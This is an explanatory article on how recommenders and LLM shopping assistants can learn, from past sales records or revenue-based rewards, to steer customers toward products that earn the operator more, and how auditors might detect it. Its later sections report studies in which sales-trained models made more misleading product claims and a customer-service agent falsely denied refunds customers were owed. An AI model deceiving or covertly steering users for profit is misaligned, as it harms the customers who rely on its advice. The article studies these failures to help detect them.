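# Detecting steering toward an operator's profit that a model learned from past sales data

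## What learned steering is and who has to find it

Learned steering is a fault that can arise in any system that recommends things to people on a firm's behalf. The firm, called the operator, earns money from what users choose. During training, the system learns to steer users toward options that earn the operator more, for a reason other than the value of those options to users, even though nobody asked it to. It learns this from records of past sales or from the reward used in training.

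A hypothetical retailer has a shopping assistant on its website and sells two home routers, H and L. Both cost $100 and have the same speed, range, reliability and warranty, so a customer loses nothing by choosing either. They differ in brand and in the retailer's margin, the share of the price left after its costs, which is 30% on H and 8% on L. When customers ask for a router, the assistant mentions H far more often than L, though it says nothing false about H. Each sale that moves from L to H earns the retailer another $22. Yet the assistant's instructions do not mention margin, no ranking rule uses it, and the sales records on which the retailer trained the model have no column for it.

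Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23 percent made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. The conditions for learned steering also exist in systems already in use. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026) describes a production model that suggests offers during live customer-support conversations and was trained on the outcomes of earlier ones. Its developers acknowledge that such a model can absorb and amplify past bias in which products staff pitched to which customers, and that they have run no fairness audit across customer segments. They are concerned with fairness between customers, but the data can also reflect the operator's margins if those influenced what staff pitched.

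### How these systems learn

*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines a recommender as a function $f(u, i, R)$ that takes a user $u$, an item $i$ and a body of interaction data $R$, such as ratings, clicks or purchases, and returns a score for ranking the item. It calls a recommender user-oriented when its scores amount to predictions of what the user prefers. Such a recommender should score item H at least as high as item L if the recorded response to H is at least as strong as the response to L.

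The router assistant would pass that test because the records and the scores both favour H, so the order is intact. But the definition relies on the records being a fair picture of what customers wanted, and purchases also depend on exposure, meaning which options the shop showed people and how prominently.

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shopping assistant as a conversational system that is built on such a model and must also act as an interface to the shop's product systems. In practice, a search engine or recommender often fetches a shortlist, and the language model picks from it and writes the reply. A preference for H can be in either the system that fetches the shortlist or the language model.

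Both kinds of system learn from examples. When a model trains on labelled records, each record pairs an input (a request and the products on offer) with a label (the product the customer bought). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the labels better. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a response and receives a score, called the reward, instead of a correct answer. The reward might be 1 if the customer accepts the recommendation and 0 otherwise, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The data are revenue-correlated if the labels or rewards rise with the operator's income, whether or not anyone recorded that income.

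Few retailers build a language model from scratch. They take one that a developer has trained on general text and train it further on a smaller set of their own material, a step known as fine-tuning. LLaSA, a shopping assistant that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, was fine-tuned on 65,000 examples. To answer a request, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called internal activations, a term that matters for later tests. Activations change with every request, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and a tester with access can record them.

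### Four things that look alike from outside

When a customer gets H, or a researcher sends a thousand requests and gets H most of the time, the explanation could be learned steering, an instruction, an advertisement or a good product.

Instructed steering is steering that the operator asks for, in a prompt, a rule or a ranking formula. The practice is old, and firms are often quite open about it internally. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that commercial recommenders commonly use separate "business rules" to add more profitable items to the personalised list. A single sentence can be enough to steer a language model. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a flight-booking agent a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users do not see) that suggested giving priority to certain airlines. The agent had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored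 one that cost nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time; Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

Wu and colleagues drew the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that any bias a model had toward a particular brand would average out. This design isolates the effect of the prompt, but it would miss the router problem because learned steering is a bias of that kind.

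Steering can also happen through the questions a system asks, without any boost in the final ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a platform that prefers to ask shoppers about the attribute on which its favoured product excels. The shopper answers truthfully and the recommender follows the answer, yet it recommends the favoured product over one the shopper would have liked better. The platform acts on a commercial interest, but a model rewarded for completed sales could plausibly learn to do the same on its own.

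Disclosed advertising is the easiest of the four to recognise. When OpenAI began showing ads to some US users in February 2026, it said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they would be labelled "sponsored", kept separate from the answer and have no influence on it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found that the major assistants carrying ads as of May 2026 commonly placed them in clearly labelled, separate units, while Anthropic had committed to keeping Claude free of ads. An operator could keep ads out of its answers and still have the router problem, since no advertiser is involved in it. The tilt is in the unlabelled answer, which readers have been told to trust.

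The remaining explanation is an honest preference for a product that happens to be profitable. Suppose H were the sturdier router. Fewer customers would return it, which would raise the retailer's margin, and a loyal assistant would recommend it more. Recommendations would then track margin without any steering. The example rules this out by making the routers equal, but real products seldom are, so a test that only correlates recommendations with margin will flag some systems that don't steer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* guards against this by including cases in which the sponsored item is the best one for the shopper.

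Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between how likely a system is to recommend a product when someone has intervened in the process that generates its answers and how likely it would have been to do so without the intervention. They list three sources of intervention: paid advertising, a platform favouring its own products, and outsiders tampering with what the model reads. They observe that all three have similar visible effects but call for different remedies. Learned steering is closest to a platform favouring its own products, but it doesn't fit that category neatly because the platform never decided to do it. The comparison is also harder to make than for a tilted prompt, where the same model can be run with the sentence deleted, because it requires a model trained on different data, and usually nobody has built one.

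### Who can test, and what each can see

Customers will probably not detect learned steering. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, against 22.4% with ordinary search placement. They asked participants which books the system had promoted, and gave a score of zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. Accuracy averaged 17.9% under open persuasion, 9.5% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, and 3.6% when it only listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. The steering in this study was instructed, not learned, but a model that names H more often without sales talk most resembles the neutral condition. Learned steering is even harder for a single customer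 to detect, because one recommendation of H is unremarkable and the pattern appears only across many conversations.

That leaves the operator, outside researchers and official examiners. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the usual terms for what a tester can access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. The table applies these terms to a retailer's assistant.

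| What a tester would want | Operator | Outside researcher | Official examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests of its own design | Yes | Yes, through the public assistant | Yes |
| System prompt, business rules, ranking formula | Yes | No | If the law lets it demand them |
| Weights and internal activations | Yes if it hosts the model; usually not if it rents one | No, except on an open model used as a stand-in | If the law lets it demand them |
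| Training records and reward | Yes for its own fine-tuning; usually not for the supplier's earlier training | No | If the law lets it demand them and the firm kept them |
| Logs of what past customers were shown | Yes, if it kept them | No | If the law lets it demand them and the firm kept them |
| Margin on each product | Yes | Rough estimates at best | If the law lets it demand them |
| A version retrained on altered data | Yes, at a cost | Only on a stand-in | If it can require the firm to make one |

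The operator is by far the best placed to detect learned steering, though the evidence may be spread across departments. Its engineers may never have seen a margin figure, and its accountants have no reason to look at the model. The larger difficulty is that the operator has little motive to look, because learned steering raises income and the figures a retailer watches will look healthy. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a related point about assistants that developers tune to keep users engaged: a correction can improve the outputs while leaving the developer with the same conflict of interest when it makes its next decision. An operator's finding that its own assistant does not steer users therefore deserves somewhat less weight.

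An outside researcher can see little beyond the assistant's answers. Casper and colleagues list the problems with relying on answers alone. There are too many possible inputs to cover, the results depend on which ones the tester thought of, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The system's components also stay hidden, so a researcher who sees H recommended cannot tell whether the language model preferred it or a business rule had already removed L from the shortlist, which would be a different fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. Both positions seem right for the router case, because answers can establish that the assistant favours H but are weak evidence of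 why.

However, the test has to use the actual system. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier work queried models through developers' interfaces instead of through the products consumers use. A researcher who tests the general model this way, instead of the retailer's assistant, leaves out the retailer's fine-tuning, which may have introduced a preference for H.

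An official examiner's access depends on the statute and on the wording of the demand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that white-box access typically covers the weights, the training procedure and the source code but not the training data. That gap may be tolerable for most faults, but learned steering comes from the training data, so an examiner has to ask for the training records and the exposure logs by name.

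### Why the lack of intent makes the search harder

A leaked file or a former employee can prove instructed steering, because somebody wrote the prompt and somebody approved the rule. The retailer in the example has no such file. Its engineers could truthfully swear that they built nothing to favour high-margin products, and its managers that they never asked for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission raised this possibility for brokers in *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), which refers to firms putting their own interests first "intentionally or unintentionally". Asking the assistant why it chose H is little help either, since Casper and colleagues report that explanations drawn from black-box access alone are often unreliable.

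The same problem arose earlier in discrimination law. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* argues that discrimination resulting from data mining is almost always an unintended product of the algorithm's use, which makes its source unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court. Even deliberate discrimination is harder to detect when it works through a proxy, a visible feature that carries information about a hidden one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the US retailer Target, which reportedly used purchases of about 25 products to estimate whether customers were pregnant. An organisation could use such a score to turn pregnant women away without ever mentioning pregnancy. Someone chose the proxy in that example, whereas in the router case brand stands in for margin without anyone having chosen it.

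*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) takes a more hopeful view. A court has to guess at motives to learn why a manager hired one salesperson over another, but an investigator can read an algorithm's objective function, the formal statement of what its builders trained it to predict. This advantage is real but limited for learned steering. The retailer's objective would be "predict which product the customer will buy", which is accurate but does not include margin. An investigator needs the history behind the purchases, above all which router the shop displayed first and for how long. The paper also recommends that firms store their records and data so that opponents in a lawsuit can obtain them. A retailer has to keep its sales records for its accounts, but it may have deleted the page layouts from three years ago by the time anyone asks for them.

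## How past sales teach a model to prefer profitable products

The preference for H in the router shop began before anyone trained a model. Someone decided which router to put at the top of the page, how hard staff should pitch it and what counted as a successful conversation, and each decision affected the sales records. A model can also learn the preference later, from a reward that is higher for bigger sales or from sales made by its own earlier versions. These five routes often combine, and none of them requires margin figures in the data.

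### The shop showed one router more often

Suppose the shop had 10,000 visitors in the year before it trained the assistant. Because H earned more, the page layout showed H to 8,000 of them and L to the other 2,000. The routers are equally good, and 10% of each group bought the one they saw. The records therefore hold 800 sales of H and 200 of L, and a model fitted to those purchases will favor H four to one, although the customers had no preference between the two.

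Anyone who knows the layouts can correct for this by dividing each router's sales by the share of visitors who saw it. H sold 800 and reached 80% of visitors, while L sold 200 and reached 20%. Both divisions give 1,000, which is roughly what each router would have sold if every visitor had seen it.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, turned this division into a general method for training and testing recommenders, called inverse-propensity scoring. The propensity is the probability that the records contain a given user's response to a given item. In the router shop, it is the probability that the visitor saw that router. The method estimates a model's average error as

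$$\text{average error} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{records}}\frac{d_j}{P_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible pairs of a user and an item, $j$ runs over the pairs on record, $d_j$ is the model's error on a pair and $P_j$ is that pair's propensity. A pair enters the sum with probability $P_j$ and has weight $1/P_j$ when it does, so on average it contributes exactly its own error, as if the records were complete. With purchases in place of errors, and each router taken separately, the same formula gives a purchase rate of 10% for both.

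Skipping the correction can reverse a comparison between two models. Schnabel and colleagues took a set of film ratings in which they knew every value and hid about 95% of them, in a pattern that imitated how people choose what to rate. They then scored two sets of predictions. One mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the other made the less serious mistake of predicting five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but the uncorrected estimates were 0.011 and 0.173. The worse predictions looked far better because people seldom rate films they dislike, so the one-star mistakes hardly appeared in the data. The corrected estimates matched the true values.

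The method requires every propensity to be above zero and either known or possible to estimate. If the shop never showed L, there are no sales of L to reweight. If it showed L to only 20 visitors, it would expect two sales, each counted as 500, and one extra sale would raise the estimate by half. A shop that has deleted its old page layouts may have to guess the propensities.

### Staff pushed it harder

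Suppose that staff also pitched H with more enthusiasm and followed up with a phone call, and that this raised its purchase rate from 10% to 14%. The records show 1,120 sales of H and 200 of L. Dividing each number by the share of customers who saw that product gives 1,400 and 1,000, so a 1.4 to 1 preference for H remains. This correction for exposure can't remove it because the log records whether a customer saw H but not what the salesperson said.

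The closest published analysis concerns search engines. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, studied trust bias, the tendency of users to click on a top result because they trust the ranking, even when the result does not suit them. They write the probability of a click on an item at rank $k$ as

$$P(\text{click}) = \alpha_k\, P(\text{relevant}) + \beta_k$$

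where $\beta_k$ is the chance that a user looks at an unsuitable item and clicks on it anyway, and $\alpha_k$ is the extra chance of a click if the item is suitable. Inverse-propensity scoring can only multiply. It makes up for clicks that are missing because users never looked, but it cannot remove clicks that should not be there, and Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no choice of weights fixes this in general. Their own method subtracts as well as reweights.

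The same approach would correct the router figures. The pitch caused 320 of the 1,120 sales of H, and removing them before dividing by exposure brings H back to 1,000. But the shop has to know how many sales the pitch caused. A search company can estimate trust bias from how users behave at different ranks. A shop whose staff pitched H to everyone has no sales of H made without the pitch to compare with.

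Unrecorded differences between customers can produce the same pattern in the data even without pressure. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) states that the correction also requires unconfoundedness, which means that among people and items with the same recorded features, exposure must be unrelated to the outcome. Suppose half the visitors are keen and buy 15% of the time, half are browsing and buy 5% of the time, and staff tend to show H to the keen ones.

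| Visitors | Saw H | Bought H | Saw L | Bought L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 keen | 4,500 | 675 | 500 | 75 |
| 5,000 browsing | 3,500 | 175 | 1,500 | 75 |
| All 10,000 | 8,000 | 850 | 2,000 | 150 |

Dividing the totals by exposure gives 1,062 sales for H and 750 for L, which is again about 1.4 to 1. Li and colleagues prove that the error left after the correction equals a covariance,

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{s}{p},\; y\right)$$

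where, for each pair of a user and an item, $s$ is 1 if the pair is on record and 0 if not, $p$ is the propensity calculated from recorded features alone, and $y$ is the quantity to be averaged. With purchases as that quantity, the covariance is +0.6 percentage points for H and −2.5 for L, which accounts for the whole gap. If staff had noted who seemed keen, the shop could have corrected each row separately and got 1,000 for both routers. Without that note, an analyst who finds a leftover preference of 1.4 to 1 cannot tell whether it came from a pitch, from the choice of customers, or from H being the better router.

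*Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) states that nobody can check the condition in a real recommender unless the data include every factor that affects the user's decision. It also warns that ignoring such factors can make a system recommend too many inexpensive items, so a hidden factor does not always benefit the operator.

*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews the two main remedies researchers have proposed. One assumes a limit on how far the true propensities can differ from the estimated ones and trains the model for the worst case within that limit. Li and colleagues object that the data cannot confirm this assumption. The other adds a small set of responses to items that the operator showed at random. Random display provides better evidence, but it costs money and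 annoys users. In the router shop, it would also solve only part of the problem, because H would still sell at 14% if staff kept pitching it harder during the trial.

### The label recorded what was good for the firm

Even perfect exposure logs would not help if the label is wrong. Suppose the shop marks a past conversation as a success when the customer also bought an extended warranty. A customer who needed the warranty and a customer who was talked into it get the same label, so the model learns to produce more of both kinds of sale. A broadband provider has a similar problem if it counts a support chat as successful when the customer is still subscribed 90 days later, because fixing the fault and making cancellation difficult can both keep the customer subscribed.

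A well-documented case of a label that didn't match the intended goal comes from US healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The developer had deliberately left race out of the inputs.

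Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to compare people to whom the algorithm gave the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The gap arose because the algorithm was trained to predict costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care and less trust in it, so a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate their needs. In a simulation that removed the health gap at each score, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

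This algorithm would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. At the median score, the following year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the predictions were about right for both groups. A retailer that defends its assistant by showing how well it predicts purchases is relying on the same kind of check, which can miss steering toward profitable products.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84% with no other change to the model. This is strong evidence that the label caused the problem. Retraining on corrected data can also test for learned steering.

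The healthcare case differs from the router shop in two ways. Cost was a defensible target, because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the harm fell along racial lines instead of becoming profit for the operator. But the mechanism is the same, since the label measured something the organisation cared about and had on file, and it differed systematically from what the people affected needed. A shop has some better labels available, such as returns, complaints and answers to a survey six months later, but a shop that kept none of them has little to compare. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the least biased label in the same healthcare setting from only 1,024 patients, but it had recorded health outcomes to choose from.

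### The reward paid for bigger sales

In reinforcement learning, the reward can directly include the operator's income. Suppose routers H and L both cost $100 and each sells 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for each purchase averages 0.1 for either router, and a reward equal to the value of the basket averages $10 for either. A reward equal to profit averages $3 for H and $0.80 for L, so it is the only one of the three that favors H. A reward for each purchase would favor H only if H were easier to sell, but it does encourage whatever language leads to a sale, an effect that experiments on language models have tested.

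Rewarding a model for basket value distorts its choice between products at different prices. If a third router costs $160 and 7% of customers would buy it, its expected basket value is $11.20, compared with $10 for H or L, so the reward favours it although fewer people want it. If expensive products also have higher margins, as they do in many shops, the model will move toward high-margin products even if it is never given the margins.

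Rewards of this kind are in current use. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model, a separate model that predicts how a user will respond to a list of recommendations so that the main system has something to learn from. For each item it multiplies the predicted chance of a click, the predicted chance of a purchase after the click and the display price, and it adds up the results:

$$V = \sum_{\text{items}} P(\text{click}) \times P(\text{purchase after click}) \times \text{price}$$

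The total $V$ is the expected value of the sales from the list. The reward combines $V$ with scores for clicks and purchases, so whether the $160 router would win overall depends on the weights. *OneMall* (2026) covers the shopping service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. It likewise trains on a weighted sum of clicks, purchases and a measure of sales value, and calls these the core business objectives.

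The MARS developers built their reward model because real sales are sparse. When they scored lists with a formula that matched them against recorded behaviour, 26% of the lists scored zero, and in 52% of requests all the candidate lists tied. The learned model nearly eliminated both problems by predicting a response where the formula had found none, but it learned to make those predictions from past behaviour. If H's sales were inflated by exposure or pressure, a reward model can spread that advantage to requests for which nobody bought a router.

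*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) confirms part of this. Companies commonly reuse their existing ranking model as the reward model, but the paper notes that such rankers are unreliable on some examples because they learned from logs biased by which items customers were shown. Its solution, which improved results in live tests, is to apply the reward mainly where the new model is uncertain and the ranker can pick out the item the customer actually chose. This is less reassuring for the router shop, where customers chose H in four sales out of five because of the layout.

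Income can also influence a model after training, when the operator decides which version to keep. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026) describes a five-day test of a recommender on 5% of live traffic at WeChat Channels, a Chinese video service. The main measure, transaction value from advertising recommendations, rose 1.23%, and the paper suggests that the system had become better at surfacing items of high commercial value. An operator that repeatedly keeps whichever version sells more is selecting for income, even if every version was trained only to predict clicks.

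### The model's own sales became the next training set

Once the assistant is live, its recommendations determine what customers see, and the resulting sales go into the data for the next version. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop, in which items near the top of a list get more attention, sell more, and look stronger when the operator retrains the model.

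Suppose each new version shows the two routers in proportion to their recorded sales. If both sell 10% of the times they are shown, H keeps its 80% share of exposure indefinitely, because being shown four times as often gives it four times the sales. This could continue years after the layout that started it had disappeared. If H instead keeps selling at 14%, perhaps because the assistant has copied the staff's pitch, the ratio of its exposure to the other router's grows by a factor of 1.4 with each retraining. H's share rises from 80% to 85%, then 89%, then 92% after three rounds. Removing the pitch at that point would stop the growth but leave H at 92%.

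A system that shows only the stronger seller drops L sooner, after the first retraining. L's propensity then falls to zero, so inverse-propensity scoring no longer has any sales of L to reweight. To keep this correction available, an operator has to continue showing L to some customers.

There is less field evidence for the loop than theory. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that nearly all relied on computational experiments. They cite a large field test at a North American retailer, in which a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more, so overall sales became less diverse.

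A loop of this kind amplifies whichever product was already ahead, which may not be the profitable one. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023), in *Economic Recommender Systems*, point out that popular items sometimes have lower margins, in which case the loop would cost the operator money. The loop teaches a model to steer toward profit only if something else gives the profitable product its lead. Operators may also notice and fix loops that lose them money sooner than loops that don't, though this is speculation.

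### Why deleting the margin column fails

Leaving margin figures out of the training data may not prevent a model from learning to prefer profitable products. The router shop's data never included margins, but brand served as a proxy for them.

If the shop removes the brand as well, the model can still infer margin from other features. Suppose the shop stocks 100 routers, of which 40 come with a three-year warranty. Of those 40, 36 have a high margin, and of the other 60 only 6 do. The warranty terms alone are enough to sort 90 of the 100 routers correctly into high and low margin. Price tier might work nearly as well, and the two together would probably work better. The shop could delete these features too, but customers ask about price and warranty, and an assistant that cannot see either is not much use.

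The proxy a model learns affects which new products it favours. A model that has learned to favour one brand will not favour a new product from another brand, but a model that has learned to favour long warranties can favour a new product that has one before the shop has sold any.

Researchers studying discrimination reached the same conclusion about race and sex. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue that removing a sensitive attribute from the data, known as "fairness through unawareness", leaves a hard choice between discarding nearly everything and keeping data that are still biased. The hospital algorithm is an example, since race was not among its inputs. Deleting margins also makes an investigation harder, because a tester needs them to find out whether recommendations follow profit. It makes sense to keep the margins out of training but available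 for the audit.

### Recommenders that weigh profit on purpose

Many systems favour profitable products by design. De Biasio and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on what they call economic recommender systems, which use price and profit information to raise an organisation's profitability directly. Some match customers to prices they are comfortable with, but others promote products because selling them benefits the firm.

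An early example shows how visible the profit motive is in such a design. Das, Mathieu and Ricketts (2009), in *Maximizing profit using recommender systems*, start from a customer's predicted rating $c_i$ for each item and look for the displayed ratings $r_i$ that earn the vendor most, provided that they stay similar enough to the predictions for the customer to go on trusting them. A threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 sets how similar. In the simpler of their two models, the answer has the form

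$$r_i = \frac{c_i}{\tau} + k\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the profit on the item and $k$ is a positive number that shrinks to zero as $\tau$ approaches 1. With $\tau = 0.9$, the vendor earns at least 22% more than by displaying honest predictions, assuming that customers buy in proportion to the ratings they see. An examiner who reads this formula can find the profit term, set it to zero and see what changes. H and L would have the same $c_i$, so the term $k\,p_i$ would be the entire reason for preferring H. Learned steering has no such term, and the preference is spread across weights that also encode what customers want.

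Research on these systems also suggests that favoring profitable products may barely change ordinary measures of quality. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) describes a simulation that gave each film in a standard dataset a random profit averaging $2, then moved profitable films up each user's top ten as long as their predicted rating stayed above a threshold. With the threshold at about 4.5 stars, average profit rose by roughly 50% with minimal loss of accuracy. The profits were invented and the simulation assumed that everyone buys one film from the list, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to real gains. The paper also cites a field study of email recommendations in which balancing relevance against profit earned more and did not immediately reduce customers' trust. An operator therefore can't rely on falling accuracy or complaints to reveal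 steering. When a model learns the steering from past sales, its accuracy could even be overstated, because the shop would be measuring it on the same records that taught the model to prefer H.

If press reports are right, Amazon's product search falls between a design that openly weighs profit and a model that learned to favour it. *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (Wall Street Journal, 2019) relied on unnamed people who had worked on the project. They said retail executives wanted to add a product's "contribution profit", what remains after costs such as shipping and advertising, to the more than 100 variables that ranked search results. Amazon's lawyers reportedly rejected this, citing the €2.42 billion fine that European regulators had imposed on Google for favouring its own shopping service.

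The engineers then reportedly added profitability to the measures they used to judge proposed changes to the algorithm. They tested each new variable on a subset of shoppers for several weeks and compared profit, unit sales and other results with those of a control group. One person involved said a review committee sent engineers back when their variable lowered the profit score. Another called the approved variables "proxies" for profit, which an outsider might not recognise as such. The variables also had to improve other measures, and they could be good for customers too.

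Amazon denied the central claim, telling The Wall Street Journal that it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It said that it considers long-term profitability when testing features, but only as one of several measures. For example, it said it had made items available for same-day delivery easier to find even though this hurt profits. In a statement carried by Search Engine Land, it called profitability "just one metric" and not a key driver of what customers see.

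The two accounts are close. Amazon could truthfully say that profit was not a ranking criterion if engineers had used it only to choose which criteria to adopt. The remaining dispute is over how much weight profit had in that choice, and unnamed sources cannot settle this against a company's denial. If the sources are right, the steering was instructed, because people chose the variables with profit in mind, but someone reading the finished formula would not have found profit in it. The useful evidence would be the test results for each proposed variable and the committee's reasons for rejecting some.

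## What happens when language models are trained on sales and approval

Unlike a recommender, which only ranks products, a shopping assistant also writes about them, so training it on sales can change what it tells customers as well as which product it recommends. Between 2024 and 2026, four research teams trained language models on approval, sales or money and measured what else changed. Most of this work rewarded only a result, such as a customer's choice, whereas other experiments told a model to favour sponsors or deliberately trained it to do so. The findings are mixed, and the best-known figures look weaker in the underlying data than in summaries.

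### Rewarding the pitch that sells

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to sell electronics. Each model wrote two pitches for a product from its real Amazon description and was told to stay truthful. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities, who each read both pitches and picked one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the pitch from each pair that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the reasons customers gave. Both versions used one pass through 1,024 products, and the researchers tested the resulting models on 1,024 others.

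Another model, GPT-4o, then checked each pitch against the product description for misrepresentation. For a watch case, the untrained model's pitch did not mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the model's pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After training on the customers' reasons as well, its pitch described the material as soft silicone, which the product description does not mention.

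The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from a test in which customers chose between two pitches for the same product. The trained Llama model won 56.3% of these contests against its untrained version, which does not mean that a shop would sell 6.3% more goods. The 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. The two figures also come from different versions of the training, and the version that won 56.3% of contests raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

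Even the 14.0% rise is unreliable. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of pitches before training and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% after. Nearly the whole rise therefore depends on one low reading before training. They also repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, which gives eight results for sales.

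| Model | Simulated customers | Trained on | Contests won | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Biographies | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama | Biographies | Pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen | Biographies | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen | Biographies | Pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
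| Llama | Demographics | Winning pitches | 58.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Llama | Demographics | Pitches and reasons | 57.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Winning pitches | 54.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Qwen | Demographics | Pitches and reasons | 57.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Misrepresentation rose in all eight cases, though in the last one the rise is too small to show after rounding. The clearest rise was from 2.4% to 3.6%, where every reading after training was higher than every reading before it. But larger sales gains did not bring larger rises in misrepresentation. Qwen's sales barely improved with the first set of customers, yet it had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation. With the second set, its sales improved by nearly eight points and its misrepresentation hardly changed. The repeated readings measure only the judge's inconsistency, not how much the results would vary between training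 runs.

The evidence for the persuasive effect is stronger. El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions from the untrained Llama model and the version trained on pitches and reasons. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from simulated customers. False claims can explain little of this gain. If the judge flagged 2.6% of pitches and every one of them won its comparison, they would add about 1.3 points to an even split, and the actual gain was about six points.

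Most of what the model learned was therefore a more appealing way to write. This is consistent with the router assistant that says nothing false about H. But El and Zou never gave the model a choice of products. If training made pitches for H and L equally persuasive, customers would have no new reason to prefer either.

### A business reward that barely moved the rate of lying

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is the main evidence on the other side. It introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a firm that would rather not give customers what they are owed. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to a bank card, but the firm prefers to give store credit. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question about what the policy allows and score the conversation only if it answers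 correctly, so a later false denial is hard to attribute to ignorance.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B by rewarding it when a conversation ended the way the firm preferred. After 50 steps of online reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from conversations it had just generated, its rate of lying went from 51% to 53% (the 95% interval for the change was −6 to +10 points). Two other methods, which used conversations collected in advance, had no larger effect. Fine-tuning on the best conversations changed the rate by 1 point, and training on pairs of better and worse conversations left it about the same.

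Even training the model toward conversations that a judge had marked as deceptive did not clearly change how often it lied. The rate rose by 5 percentage points with one method and 8 with the other, but both uncertainty intervals included zero. Only fine-tuning toward the outcome customers were owed clearly changed the rate, cutting it from 51% to 40%.

That difference may be partly due to the number of successful examples. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations ended in the outcome the firm preferred, while 49% ended with the customer getting what was owed, so training toward honesty had about five times as many successful examples. The researchers did not tune the learning rate or the size of the trainable part of the model. They warn that their results apply to this training set-up and do not show that longer or different training would also fail.

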